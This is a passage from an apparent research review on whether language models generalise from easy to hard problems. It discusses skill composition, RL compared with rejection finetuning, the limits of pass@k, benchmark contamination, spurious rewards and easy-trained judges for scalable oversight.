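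The explanations also differ on which training data should work. If elicitation is the right explanation, single-skill examples should help about as much as examples that combine two skills, because both demonstrate correct answers. If skill combination is right, at least some of the examples must combine skills. Once a model has learned to do this, it should also be able to combine pairs of skills that never occurred together in training.

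### Reusable methods in the pretraining data

This explanation requires pretraining to teach reusable methods, not only answers to particular questions. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such methods in 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, they identified the documents that most influenced answers to three kinds of simple mathematics problem, and compared them with the documents that most influenced answers to factual questions.

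The models relied on a mostly different set of documents for each factual question. In mathematics, a document that influenced the answer to one question often had a similar influence on answers to other questions of the same kind. Many of the most influential documents showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. We would expect this if the models had learned a general method from many documents, since recalling stored answers would require different documents for each question. But the tasks were simple, so the result doesn't show that a model can combine methods from separate documents into a longer solution.

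In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that models acquire skills in a consistent order during pretraining, with simple skills before the combinations that depend on them. They call this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. To test it, they wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, using versions saved during the first trillion tokens of pretraining.

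A task "emerged" when a model's accuracy first passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%. Tasks emerged in a similar order across models. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally harder and composite tasks. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19, it emerged before one of them, and in 3, before both.

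Some of this ordering follows from compounding errors. A model that does each of two parts correctly 85% of the time will do both correctly only about 72% of the time. Both parts can therefore pass the 80% threshold before the composite does, even if combining them takes no extra skill. The agreement between models also depends on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead defined emergence as reaching a given fraction of each model's own best score, the correlations dropped substantially.

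Another result from the same experiments is better evidence that combining skills is a separate skill. Liu and colleagues predicted how accuracy on each composite task would change during training, using the curves of tasks that produced similar activations inside the model. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model, when they could use both simple and composite tasks, and 19 to 32 when they could use only simple ones. So composite tasks seem to have something in common that their parts lack. Pretraining didn't always teach this, since composites that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout.

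### Finetuning on short combinations

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested whether finetuning can teach models to combine skills. They used Skill-Mix, which asks a model to write a short text on a given topic that demonstrates k language skills, such as a metaphor or a particular kind of logical argument. The text can have at most k − 1 sentences (or one when k is 1), so when k is more than 1, at least one sentence must combine skills.

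They took 13,957 texts by GPT-4 that demonstrated one, two or three skills and had received full marks, and finetuned smaller models on them. All the two- and three-skill texts used 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The main test used 48 other skills, from categories such as reasoning, common sense and theory of mind. These are the shares of texts by Llama-2-13B-Chat that received full marks on that test:

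| Skills per training text | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Training on single skills hardly helped the model combine three. It demonstrated one skill 87% of the time, so if errors were independent it should have combined three about 66% of the time, but it did so only 5% of the time. The sentence limit and the need for a coherent text explain some of the gap. Adding training texts with two skills raised the score on three skills to 25%, although no training text combined three. But the gain shrank quickly as the number of skills grew, and the model still almost never combined five.

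The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, so finetuning had included each of the 48 test skills and only their combinations were new. This weakens the claim that the models could combine skills absent from finetuning, but it makes the experiment a closer match for the explanation, in which a model can already do each part and has to learn to combine them.

Harder training texts were still more useful than easy ones. Training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of them with three skills, gave better results at every level from two to five skills than training on about 10,000 texts with one or two. Zhao and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus grade the models' texts, to check that GPT-4 wasn't favouring models that imitated its own writing, and the findings held.

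### Learning to combine functions through RL

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL can teach a model to combine skills as well. In their tasks, the model must predict the output of functions that transform a string of text. Level 1 problems have one function, Level 2 problems feed the output of one function into another, and so on up to Level 8.

First, they taught a language model the individual functions by rejection finetuning, which, like STaR, trains a model on its own correct answers. They then trained copies of this model on Level 2 problems, some with RL and others with more rejection finetuning. RL reached 64% on new Level 2 problems and 27% on Level 3, while rejection finetuning reached only 15% on Level 2 and never more than 2.6% on Level 3. RL on Level 1 problems alone left the model about as poor at combining functions as before.

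The RL model's success on Level 3 is easy-to-hard generalisation, because it had not trained on chains of three functions. But the transfer was far from complete. The model scored 64% on chains of two, which implies about 80% reliability per function. At that reliability, it would have scored 51% on chains of three instead of 27%.

The ability to combine skills also transferred to Countdown, a task in which a model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both Countdown and the string functions, then used RL only on strings. On Countdown problems with three numbers, accuracy rose from about 17% to 35% after RL that included Level 2 strings, but only to about 20% after RL on single functions. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. These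 results fit the skill-combination explanation, which predicts that the ability to combine transfers only to tasks whose parts the model knows.

RL on Level 2 also changed the kinds of errors the model made on Level 3. Beforehand, more than half of its failures came from ignoring the combination, for example by applying only one of the functions. Afterwards this mistake disappeared, and most errors came from getting a single function wrong.

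That change has a less impressive possible interpretation. Nested functions are common in computer code, so the pretraining data probably included many of them. Heavy finetuning on single functions may have trained the model to respond as if there were only one, and RL may then have restored an ability that finetuning had suppressed. Testing the original model on nested functions already familiar from pretraining would help to rule this out.

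The experiment with letter replacements supports the advantage of RL over rejection finetuning. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam and colleagues report that rejection finetuning improved their model early on and then levelled off, while RL improved it further. One likely reason is that RL also makes wrong answers less likely, including those that ignore part of the problem, while rejection finetuning only leaves them out of the training data. Supervised training can still teach a model to combine skills when the solutions come from another source, such as GPT-4 in the work of Zhao and colleagues.

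### Are single skills enough?

In most experiments, training on separate skills doesn't teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time, and then tested them on problems that need both. The models often solved more than 69% of the single-skill problems, but in almost all cases they failed when a solution had to combine the two. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on single skills didn't reliably help with combined tasks, although training on combined tasks did improve the single skills.

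If the easiest items in a dataset each require one skill, finetuning on them may do little to improve performance on items that require three, even when the model has all three skills. This limits what easy data can elicit. Items that require two skills may be easy enough to label and still teach the model to combine skills.

Computer code seems to be an exception. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models trained by RL on separate programming skills could combine them without further training. Its explanation for the contrast with *OMEGA* is that a programmer can often merge two working modules into one program, whereas the *OMEGA* problems may require a new reasoning step to connect the skills. This is plausible, but the explanation came after the results, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. Both studies found that models' scores stayed near zero on problems that require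 a qualitatively new kind of solution.

It is also disputed whether RL can teach models to combine skills when their earlier training included no examples of combination. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of small problems in modular arithmetic, using each result in the next problem. RL on chains of three to five problems worked well if earlier supervised training had included chains of two. It gave no improvement if that training had included no chains, even though the models could solve each problem separately. The paper describes this as in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

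*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found something similar with chains of four string functions. Supervised training on combined examples brought accuracy to about 40% with all 21 functions, and RL then raised it to about 50%. With the 11 functions that leave the string's length unchanged, accuracy went from 48% to 61%. Models that went straight to RL stayed below 3%, even with twice as many training tokens.

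The results may disagree because the experiments started with chains of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues started RL on chains of two, which their model could already solve fairly often when given many attempts. The other two experiments started on chains of at least three, where correct answers were probably too rare for RL to work. If so, RL can teach a model to combine skills, but the first combinations have to be short. That fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding that their models gained most from RL on problems just beyond what they could reliably solve.

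*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems by joining two of them, so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. Including these pairs in RL raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. Some of that gain may come from learning how the problems are joined, which is the same in pairs and triples. But the models learned more than the format, because they also did better on standard tests, where problems aren't joined.

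Problems that need longer chains of steps often also need new combinations of skills, so it is hard to tell which a model has learned to handle. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated the two by sorting solutions to Countdown problems according to their structure. The expression (8 + 2) × (7 − 3) is balanced because it joins two calculations of equal size, whereas 8 + (2 × (7 − 3)) nests each smaller calculation on the right-hand side of a larger one. After RL, models could handle both more numbers than in training and structures that were absent from training, so they had learned more than how to extend a chain.

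The models mastered shallow, balanced structures before deep, unbalanced ones. Right-heavy structures such as the second example remained fragile, possibly because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the 8 before it has worked out what to add to it. Two problems with the same number of steps can therefore differ in difficulty because of how the steps fit together.

### Base models with many attempts

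Most of the experiments suggesting that training can combine easier skills into harder ones use artificial tasks. For ordinary mathematics and programming problems, the best-known evidence is against it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RL, giving both up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark tested.

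In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became nearly three times as likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell. Both can happen if RL concentrates the model's attempts on fewer approaches. Suppose the base model solves problems A and B 1% of the time each. With 256 attempts at each problem, it has a 92% chance of solving A and the same chance of solving B. If RL raises its success rate to 60% on A but lowers it to 0.01% on B, its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 1% to 30%, but its chance of solving B in 256 attempts falls to about 3%.

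The sets of solved problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and an RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, an RL model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues took the GSM8K problems that the base model sometimes solved, but less than 5% of the time, and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. The same was true for 5 of 6 problems on AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could guess. Programming problems are even harder to solve by luck.

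Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods improve sampling without adding new reasoning. But after supervised finetuning on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. They take this as a sign that it had learned new ways of reasoning from the stronger model. So even on their evidence, the base model's abilities don't limit every kind of finetuning.

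Yuan and colleagues respond that tests like these provide little incentive for a model to learn anything new through RL, because the base model can already solve most of the problems. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise report in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models, given 1,024 attempts, solve nearly all of AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. Qwen2.5-7B already had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH-500, so RL had little room to expand what it could solve. This objection is weaker for the results in the table, where the base model left 31% of the competition problems unsolved and longer training still reduced its coverage.

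Another response is that the training problems may have been of the wrong kind. *Primitives and Paths* describes work that separates mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and verification. In that work, RL mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they could already plan. On newer kinds of problem, weak planning stopped them from improving. If so, RL would help much more with problems that are hard because they are long than with problems that need an unfamiliar idea.

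### What 1,024 failures can prove

Both sides use pass@k to decide whether an ability was present before training, but a finite number of failed attempts can't show that it was absent. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%.

An argument in a LessWrong discussion, *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, illustrates how long problems make this worse. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raised its reliability to 95% per step, it would solve the problem 36% of the time without having learned any step it couldn't already do.

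Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The model can now solve a whole problem that it would never have solved in practice, but it has only become more reliable at the individual steps. A commenter in the same discussion accepts the calculation but points out that this kind of gain is limited. Once every step is reliable, RL has nothing more to amplify, and the model still can't take steps that it could never take before.

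The growing gap that Yuan and colleagues found has the same ambiguity. On chains of five functions, their RL model led the starting model by about 4 points on one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024. They present this as clear evidence of a new skill, because a gap that came from better sampling should shrink with more attempts. But such a gap shrinks only once the weaker model starts to succeed. If RL raised the success rate on a problem from 0.001% to 0.1%, the gap would grow from about 0.1 points on one attempt to about 63 points with 1,024, and would close only after hundreds of thousands of attempts.

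A success among many attempts isn't conclusive either. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution, which wouldn't demonstrate mathematical ability. They consider 128 or 1,024 attempts a realistic budget, which is a sensible practical limit but doesn't mark the point at which an ability begins.

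Sampling settings also affect what a model can produce. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling with a value of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely next tokens, up to a total probability of 95%. The model can therefore never produce a solution that depends on a token outside that group, even though it gives that token some probability. This makes the base models' strong results in their study more impressive, but in a study that relies on the base model's failures, the same setting could make an ability look absent when it was only unlikely to appear.

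Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring the probability a model gives to a known correct solution, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue did. This can detect a success rate of one in a billion without a billion attempts. Yue and colleagues used a related measure and found that base models gave fairly high probability to solutions written by RL models. They tested only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so the result is weak evidence for their broader claim that all of the RL models' reasoning was already in the base models.

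### Problems that start at zero

Mayilvahanan and colleagues built *MATH-Beyond* to test for gains beyond the base model. They took problems from two large public collections, removed those with unreliable answers, and gave the rest to various open models with up to 8 billion weights. They kept 181 problems that at least one model failed in all 1,024 attempts. All the models failed the same 41 of these. Since the starting scores are zero by construction, an RL version of one of these models can't score well just by becoming more consistent on problems its base model often solves.

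Some problems chosen in this way will be ones the models failed by bad luck. If the same models tried the 181 problems again, they would probably solve some of them without any training. A fair test should therefore give the base model a fresh set of attempts and compare the RL model with that score rather than with zero.

The same bias can inflate a success. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examined eight problems that a base model and its RL version had each failed 16 times, but that a third setup had solved at least once. That setup got 9.4% of its original attempts right, but only 3.6% when given 256 attempts per problem. The first figure was too high because the setup's own successes had determined which problems were included, and the paper doesn't count these problems as evidence of new ability. Even a change as small as making the base model begin its answers with "Alright, I"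 led it to solve three of the eight problems once each.

Most problems with a success rate of zero at the start of ordinary RL seem to stay at zero. Noukhovitch (September 2026) found this for AIME problems with no success in 32 tries. Prakash and Buvanesh, who studied a graph-search task, suggest adding easier versions of such a problem to the training data. The easier versions would give the model its first successes, from which it could learn to solve harder problems. Elicitation doesn't predict this benefit.

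*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) starts from the hard problems instead. The researchers took 98 mathematics problems that a model never solved, obtained correct solutions from leading models, and identified the abilities that each solution required. They then added to the prompt a simpler problem that required one of these abilities, after a second model had checked that it didn't give away the answer. With this help, the original model solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%.

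That increase is far too large to come from bad luck in selecting the problems. The model evidently had most of what it needed but failed to bring in one part, so its zero score was a poor guide to what was missing. However, choosing a useful hint required solving each hard problem first, so the method works only where a stronger model or a person can already find the answer.

AI systems have also solved previously unsolved problems. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *On hope* (2026) discusses AI breakthroughs on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and his *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) discusses an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate hard optimisation problems. No training set could have contained labelled answers to these problems, so the systems went beyond the hardest labels available. But their success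 came from pretraining, later training and the computation they used while working on a proof, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

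## Were the hard answers or the test format already in the pretraining data?

The hard questions in most easy-to-hard experiments have published answers that a model could have memorised, unlike open problems. ARC, MMLU, StrategyQA and GSM8K were all public by 2021, two years before Meta released Llama-2-70b. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out memorised answers, and Kordi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They think that comparing bins helps, but that only questions newer than the pretraining data would remove the problem.

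The pretraining corpus may have included the exact test questions, or close variants such as the same problems in different words. Either would count as contamination. The corpus may also have included many other questions in the same format, such as choosing between options A to D. Practice on these isn't contamination, because it doesn't teach the model the test answers, but it can still raise scores.

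### What memorised answers do to the SGR

Memorised answers don't automatically inflate the SGR, because they can raise all three of the scores in it. Suppose a hard test has 100 questions. A model that has memorised none of them gets 50 right zero-shot, 54 after easy training and 60 after hard training, for an SGR of 40%. Now suppose the pretraining data included 20 typical questions from the test with their answers. The effect depends on when the model recalls them:

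| When the model recalls the 20 answers | Zero-shot | Easy | Hard | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 54 | 60 | 40% |
| Always | 60 | 63.2 | 68 | 40% |
| After easy or hard training | 50 | 63.2 | 68 | 73% |
| Only after hard training | 50 | 54 | 68 | 22% |
| Zero-shot and after hard training | 60 | 54 | 68 | −75% |

If the model always recalls the answers, every score goes up but the SGR stays the same. The SGR rises if the model needs some examples before it can recall the answers, perhaps because the zero-shot prompt looks unlike the web page where the question appeared. It falls if only hard examples trigger recall, or if training on easy ones disrupts it. Close variants of the test questions could have any of these effects too, though the model would have to adapt what it remembers.

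Practice on the format lowers the SGR. Suppose the same model had never practised multiple-choice questions and got only 40 right zero-shot, but a few examples of any difficulty taught it the format, so that it still scored 54 after easy examples and 60 after hard ones. The SGR would be (54 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 70%. With practice in pretraining, the zero-shot score would be 50 and the SGR would be (54 − 50) / (60 − 50), or 40%, even though the easy examples would be just as useful for teaching the subject. A high SGR can therefore mean that the model had practised the format too little.

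### Exact copies

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, with 34 to 344 million weights, on corpora to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to accuracy, but around 100 brought it close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero. These models were far too small to solve competition problems, so they could only rely on memory. A larger model might also learn some mathematics from the copies.

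They then finetuned the models on MATH's separate training set. This improved predictions of the test solutions for models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies, but worsened predictions for models that had trained on more. Finetuning usually helped on problems with new numbers. The heavily contaminated models therefore seem to have learned some mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorised. This may also be why some of Kordi and colleagues' models fell below their zero-shot scores.

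Long solutions were harder for the models to recall, especially when they sampled their answers with some randomness. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by remembering just one letter or phrase. Exact copies in the pretraining data therefore more plausibly explain gains on ARC and MMLU than gains on GSM8K's longest problems.

There is good evidence that some widely used models have memorised test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could complete the question word for word:

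| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, and neither model could complete the text of any question from them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of the question, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench.

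This matters for several of the earlier results. Four of Kordi and colleagues' seven models are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and MATH is one of their six benchmarks. Yue and colleagues' argument about base models also relies partly on Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. In Wu and colleagues' test, however, the model could complete the question for only four of them. It may have memorised more than four answers, since a model can reproduce an answer without being able to reproduce the question, but memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the 23.

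### Close variants

Searching for exact copies misses problems that are the same in substance. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that would teach a model enough to solve a particular test item. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and hardly any of the MBPP ones.

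When Olmo 3 was finetuned on reworded versions of half of the story problems in MuSR, its accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which had no reworded versions in the finetuning data. Accuracy didn't rise on a different set of detective stories, but this comparison is weak because the model was near chance on them. When the reworded problems were mixed into the data at a realistic rate of about 4 in 10,000, accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

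Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gains extend to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Most easy-to-hard experiments can't distinguish shallow generalisation from deeper generalisation, since their easy and hard items come from the same dataset. In one exception, from Hase and colleagues, third-grade ARC questions improved Llama-2-70b's score on college MMLU questions, so at least some of the gain carried over to another benchmark. But both benchmarks are multiple-choice, so practice with the format could still explain the gain.

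It is also debatable whether every semantic duplicate is contamination. A textbook exercise that uses the same method as a test problem would count as a semantic duplicate, but we would want a model to learn the method from textbooks. For factual questions, there is almost no distinction between contamination and legitimate learning, because a sentence that states the fact is enough to answer the question.

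Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates. If this is also true in other subjects, contamination will inflate scores on easy items more than on hard ones, so it is a weaker explanation for success on hard items.

### Practice on the format

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much practice on a benchmark's task affects scores. They compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, and estimated how much better the newer ones did on MMLU and GSM8K with the same pretraining compute. They suspected that newer models did better because developers had started to include instructions and exam-style questions in pretraining, or to choose pretraining data according to benchmark results. To test this, they finetuned every model on the same practice material, using about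 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K.

| Test | Newer models' lead before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | No significant difference |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | No significant difference |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| BBH | 2.5 points | 1.5 points (not significant) |
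| MuSR | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| MATH, Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

The older models gained by far the most from the practice. The correction may be smaller for MMLU-Pro because its questions have ten answer options, while most of the practice questions had four. With only four options per question, the newer models' lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

A further experiment suggests that the lead on MMLU came from practice, not memorised answers. ARC's usual scoring compares the probability the model gives each option as a continuation of the question, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no lead on ARC with this scoring. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points. The lead shrank to 1.4 points after practice on *other* multiple-choice questions, which could hardly have erased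 an advantage from memorised ARC answers.

The GSM8K result is harder to attribute to test format, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as how to take the test. Older models may have caught up partly by getting better at mathematics.

These results help to explain the disagreement between Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues. Llama-2-70b is one of the older models, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 are newer. An older model has more to gain from examples of any difficulty, which would raise its SGR, and a newer one has less room to improve on its zero-shot score. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the older models still lagged on MMLU and GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt. The ten examples in Hase and colleagues' prompts could therefore have made up for only part of the missing practice.

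### Gains from meaningless rewards

If a model already has what it needs to answer hard questions, even useless training might raise its score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the right format raised it by 13.8.

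If we substitute random rewards for easy data in the SGR formula, we get 21.4/29.1, or 74%. That is within the range Hase and colleagues report for easy data, even though random rewards teach the model nothing about mathematics. A high SGR therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the *content* of its easy examples.

Random rewards can have a consistent effect because GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability, for example to within 20% of its old value. On average, random rewards push the probability up as often as down, but the limit adds a correction whenever the probability leaves this range. A token with a probability of 50% is corrected upward if it falls below 40% and downward if it rises above 60%, and the two corrections roughly cancel out. A token at 85% can never reach its upper limit of 102%, so only the upward correction applies, and tokens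 that were already likely become even likelier.

Researchers disagree about what this training brings out in Qwen. Shao and colleagues point to a habit of reasoning in code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. The same training often failed with Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which might lack useful habits of this kind. Wu and colleagues argue that the training mostly brought out memorised answers. They generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained the same Qwen model on the 5-step and 10-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, but random rewards gave no reliable gain.

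That supports the memory explanation, but the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. They are long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers. Reasoning in code may help with competition problems but not with exact division. Newly written competition problems would make a fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help without contamination.

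Some of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the base Qwen models did much worse with Qwen's official chat template, which wraps the question in special markers, than without it. Much of the improvement from RL only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, differed from official or standardised results. The SGR has the same weakness, because a badly chosen zero-shot prompt makes easy training look more useful than it is.

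### Are newer questions enough?

Testing on questions written after a model's training data ends would avoid this problem, but that date is hard to establish. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) discusses Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a knowledge cut-off of January 2025. The physics olympiad took place that July, but Google released the model in February 2026. The cut-off usually describes the pretraining data, and a developer could have included the exam in later training, so a test is safe only if it is newer than the model's release.

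Comparisons of older and newer questions don't always show signs of contamination. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between word puzzles from before and after December 2024 (p = 0.129). Contamination could still have had an effect, since a modest difference could easily miss significance.

Generated test problems avoid exact copies of pretraining data without relying on dates. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates problems for 44 kinds of task, each with more than 10^15 possible versions, and sorts the tasks into easy, medium and hard. Finetuning on the easy tasks and testing on the hard ones would change the subject as well as the difficulty, from basic arithmetic to logical constraints, so varying the size of problems within one task would be better. Generated problems also don't rule out that the model practised the test format during pretraining. Only a corpus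 with known content, such as LittleLearner's or the generated arithmetic corpus, can rule that out.

No easy-to-hard study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Hase and colleagues' comparison using exam questions that are private or newer than the model. Mordig and colleagues ran a similar test for longer reasoning, using generated problems. Their models couldn't have memorised these problems, so recall of exact items doesn't explain the large gains on problems longer than the training ones.

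### How much of the transfer could this explain?

Memorised answers and familiarity with the test format could explain much of the gain on MMLU, because the gain is small. High-school examples helped Llama-2-70b answer only about 31 more college questions correctly, so a few dozen leaked answers would be enough if the examples helped the model recall them. High-school and college examples also share the same layout, which would explain why they worked equally well.

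However, third-grade examples have a similar layout, and their SGR was only 57%. If college examples helped only through their layout and the memories it triggers, that SGR should have been 100%. Layout and memories therefore account for at most about 57% of the gain from college examples, unless MMLU questions are especially good at triggering memories of other MMLU questions. This estimate is very rough, because the rest of the gain is only about 14 questions.

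On GSM8K, much of the gain from easy examples probably comes from learning how to lay out a solution, because the model's zero-shot score was so low. Recalling exact solutions from pretraining is a less likely explanation, because the solutions are long and other models do well on generated problems.

Contamination could also make Kordi and colleagues' results understate transfer. Their difficulty scores come from models' answers, so a question that many models have memorised will look easy. If the easiest bins are full of such questions, finetuning on them teaches the model little, and the gain on harder bins will be small whatever the model is capable of learning. Nobody seems to have checked this, but researchers could easily do so by giving the models the first 60% of each question, as Wu and colleagues did, and seeing whether they complete more of the questions in bin 0 than in bin 9.

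## Can easy supervision steer a model where people cannot check the answers?

A developer who wants a model to do original research has no known answers to check its work against, and may be unable to tell a good result from a convincing mistake. Training on human ratings then rewards whatever looks right to the raters, which is known as the problem of scalable oversight.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes two possible solutions. Developers can improve the supervision, for example by splitting a task into parts that people can check. Or they can train the model on a related task that people can already judge and hope that it generalises. For instance, people may struggle to judge whether a new experiment would reveal a dishonest model, but they can easily check a model's predictions about existing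 honesty tests. But nobody can directly measure whether the training carried over, because that would require judging the hard task.

### Training a solver and a judge

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training both a solver and a judge on easy problems. The solver writes solutions, and the judge, a reward model, scores them. If the judge still scores accurately on hard problems, it can pick out the solver's rare correct solutions or provide the rewards for RL.

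They used the competition problems in MATH, with Levels 1 to 3 as easy and Levels 4 and 5 as hard. Their main models were two sizes of Llemma, a version of Code Llama with further pretraining on mathematics. They finetuned the solvers on detailed solutions written by GPT-4 (from a dataset called PRM800K) or by ChatGPT (from MetaMath). These are the results for the 7-billion-weight solver:

| SFT data | PRM800K, all test problems | PRM800K, hard only | MetaMath, all test problems | MetaMath, hard only |
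|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | 20.6% | 9.9% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Easy | 19.8% | 12.2% | 30.0% | 14.9% |
| Hard | 18.4% | 13.0% | 30.4% | 15.3% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that solvers struggle to generalise from easy to hard problems and from hard to easy ones. The table is weak evidence for this. Its percentages imply that there were 262 hard test problems, so the solvers trained on easy data solved only one or two fewer of them than those trained on hard data. Solvers trained on all levels solved the fewest. Easy training data can't be the main reason all the solvers did badly on the hard problems, because training on hard data barely helped.

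The evidence of a gap is stronger for the 34-billion-parameter solver. On MetaMath, it scored 32.2% across all test problems after training on easy data, compared with 35.4% after training on all levels.

### What the judge adds

An outcome reward model scores a solution by estimating whether it reaches the right answer, while a process reward model estimates whether each step is correct. Sun and colleagues trained both kinds on easy problems, along with a combined version that often did better than either.

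They first used the judges to choose among many solutions to the same problem. Without a judge, the usual method is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Weighted voting counts each solution's vote in proportion to the judge's score.

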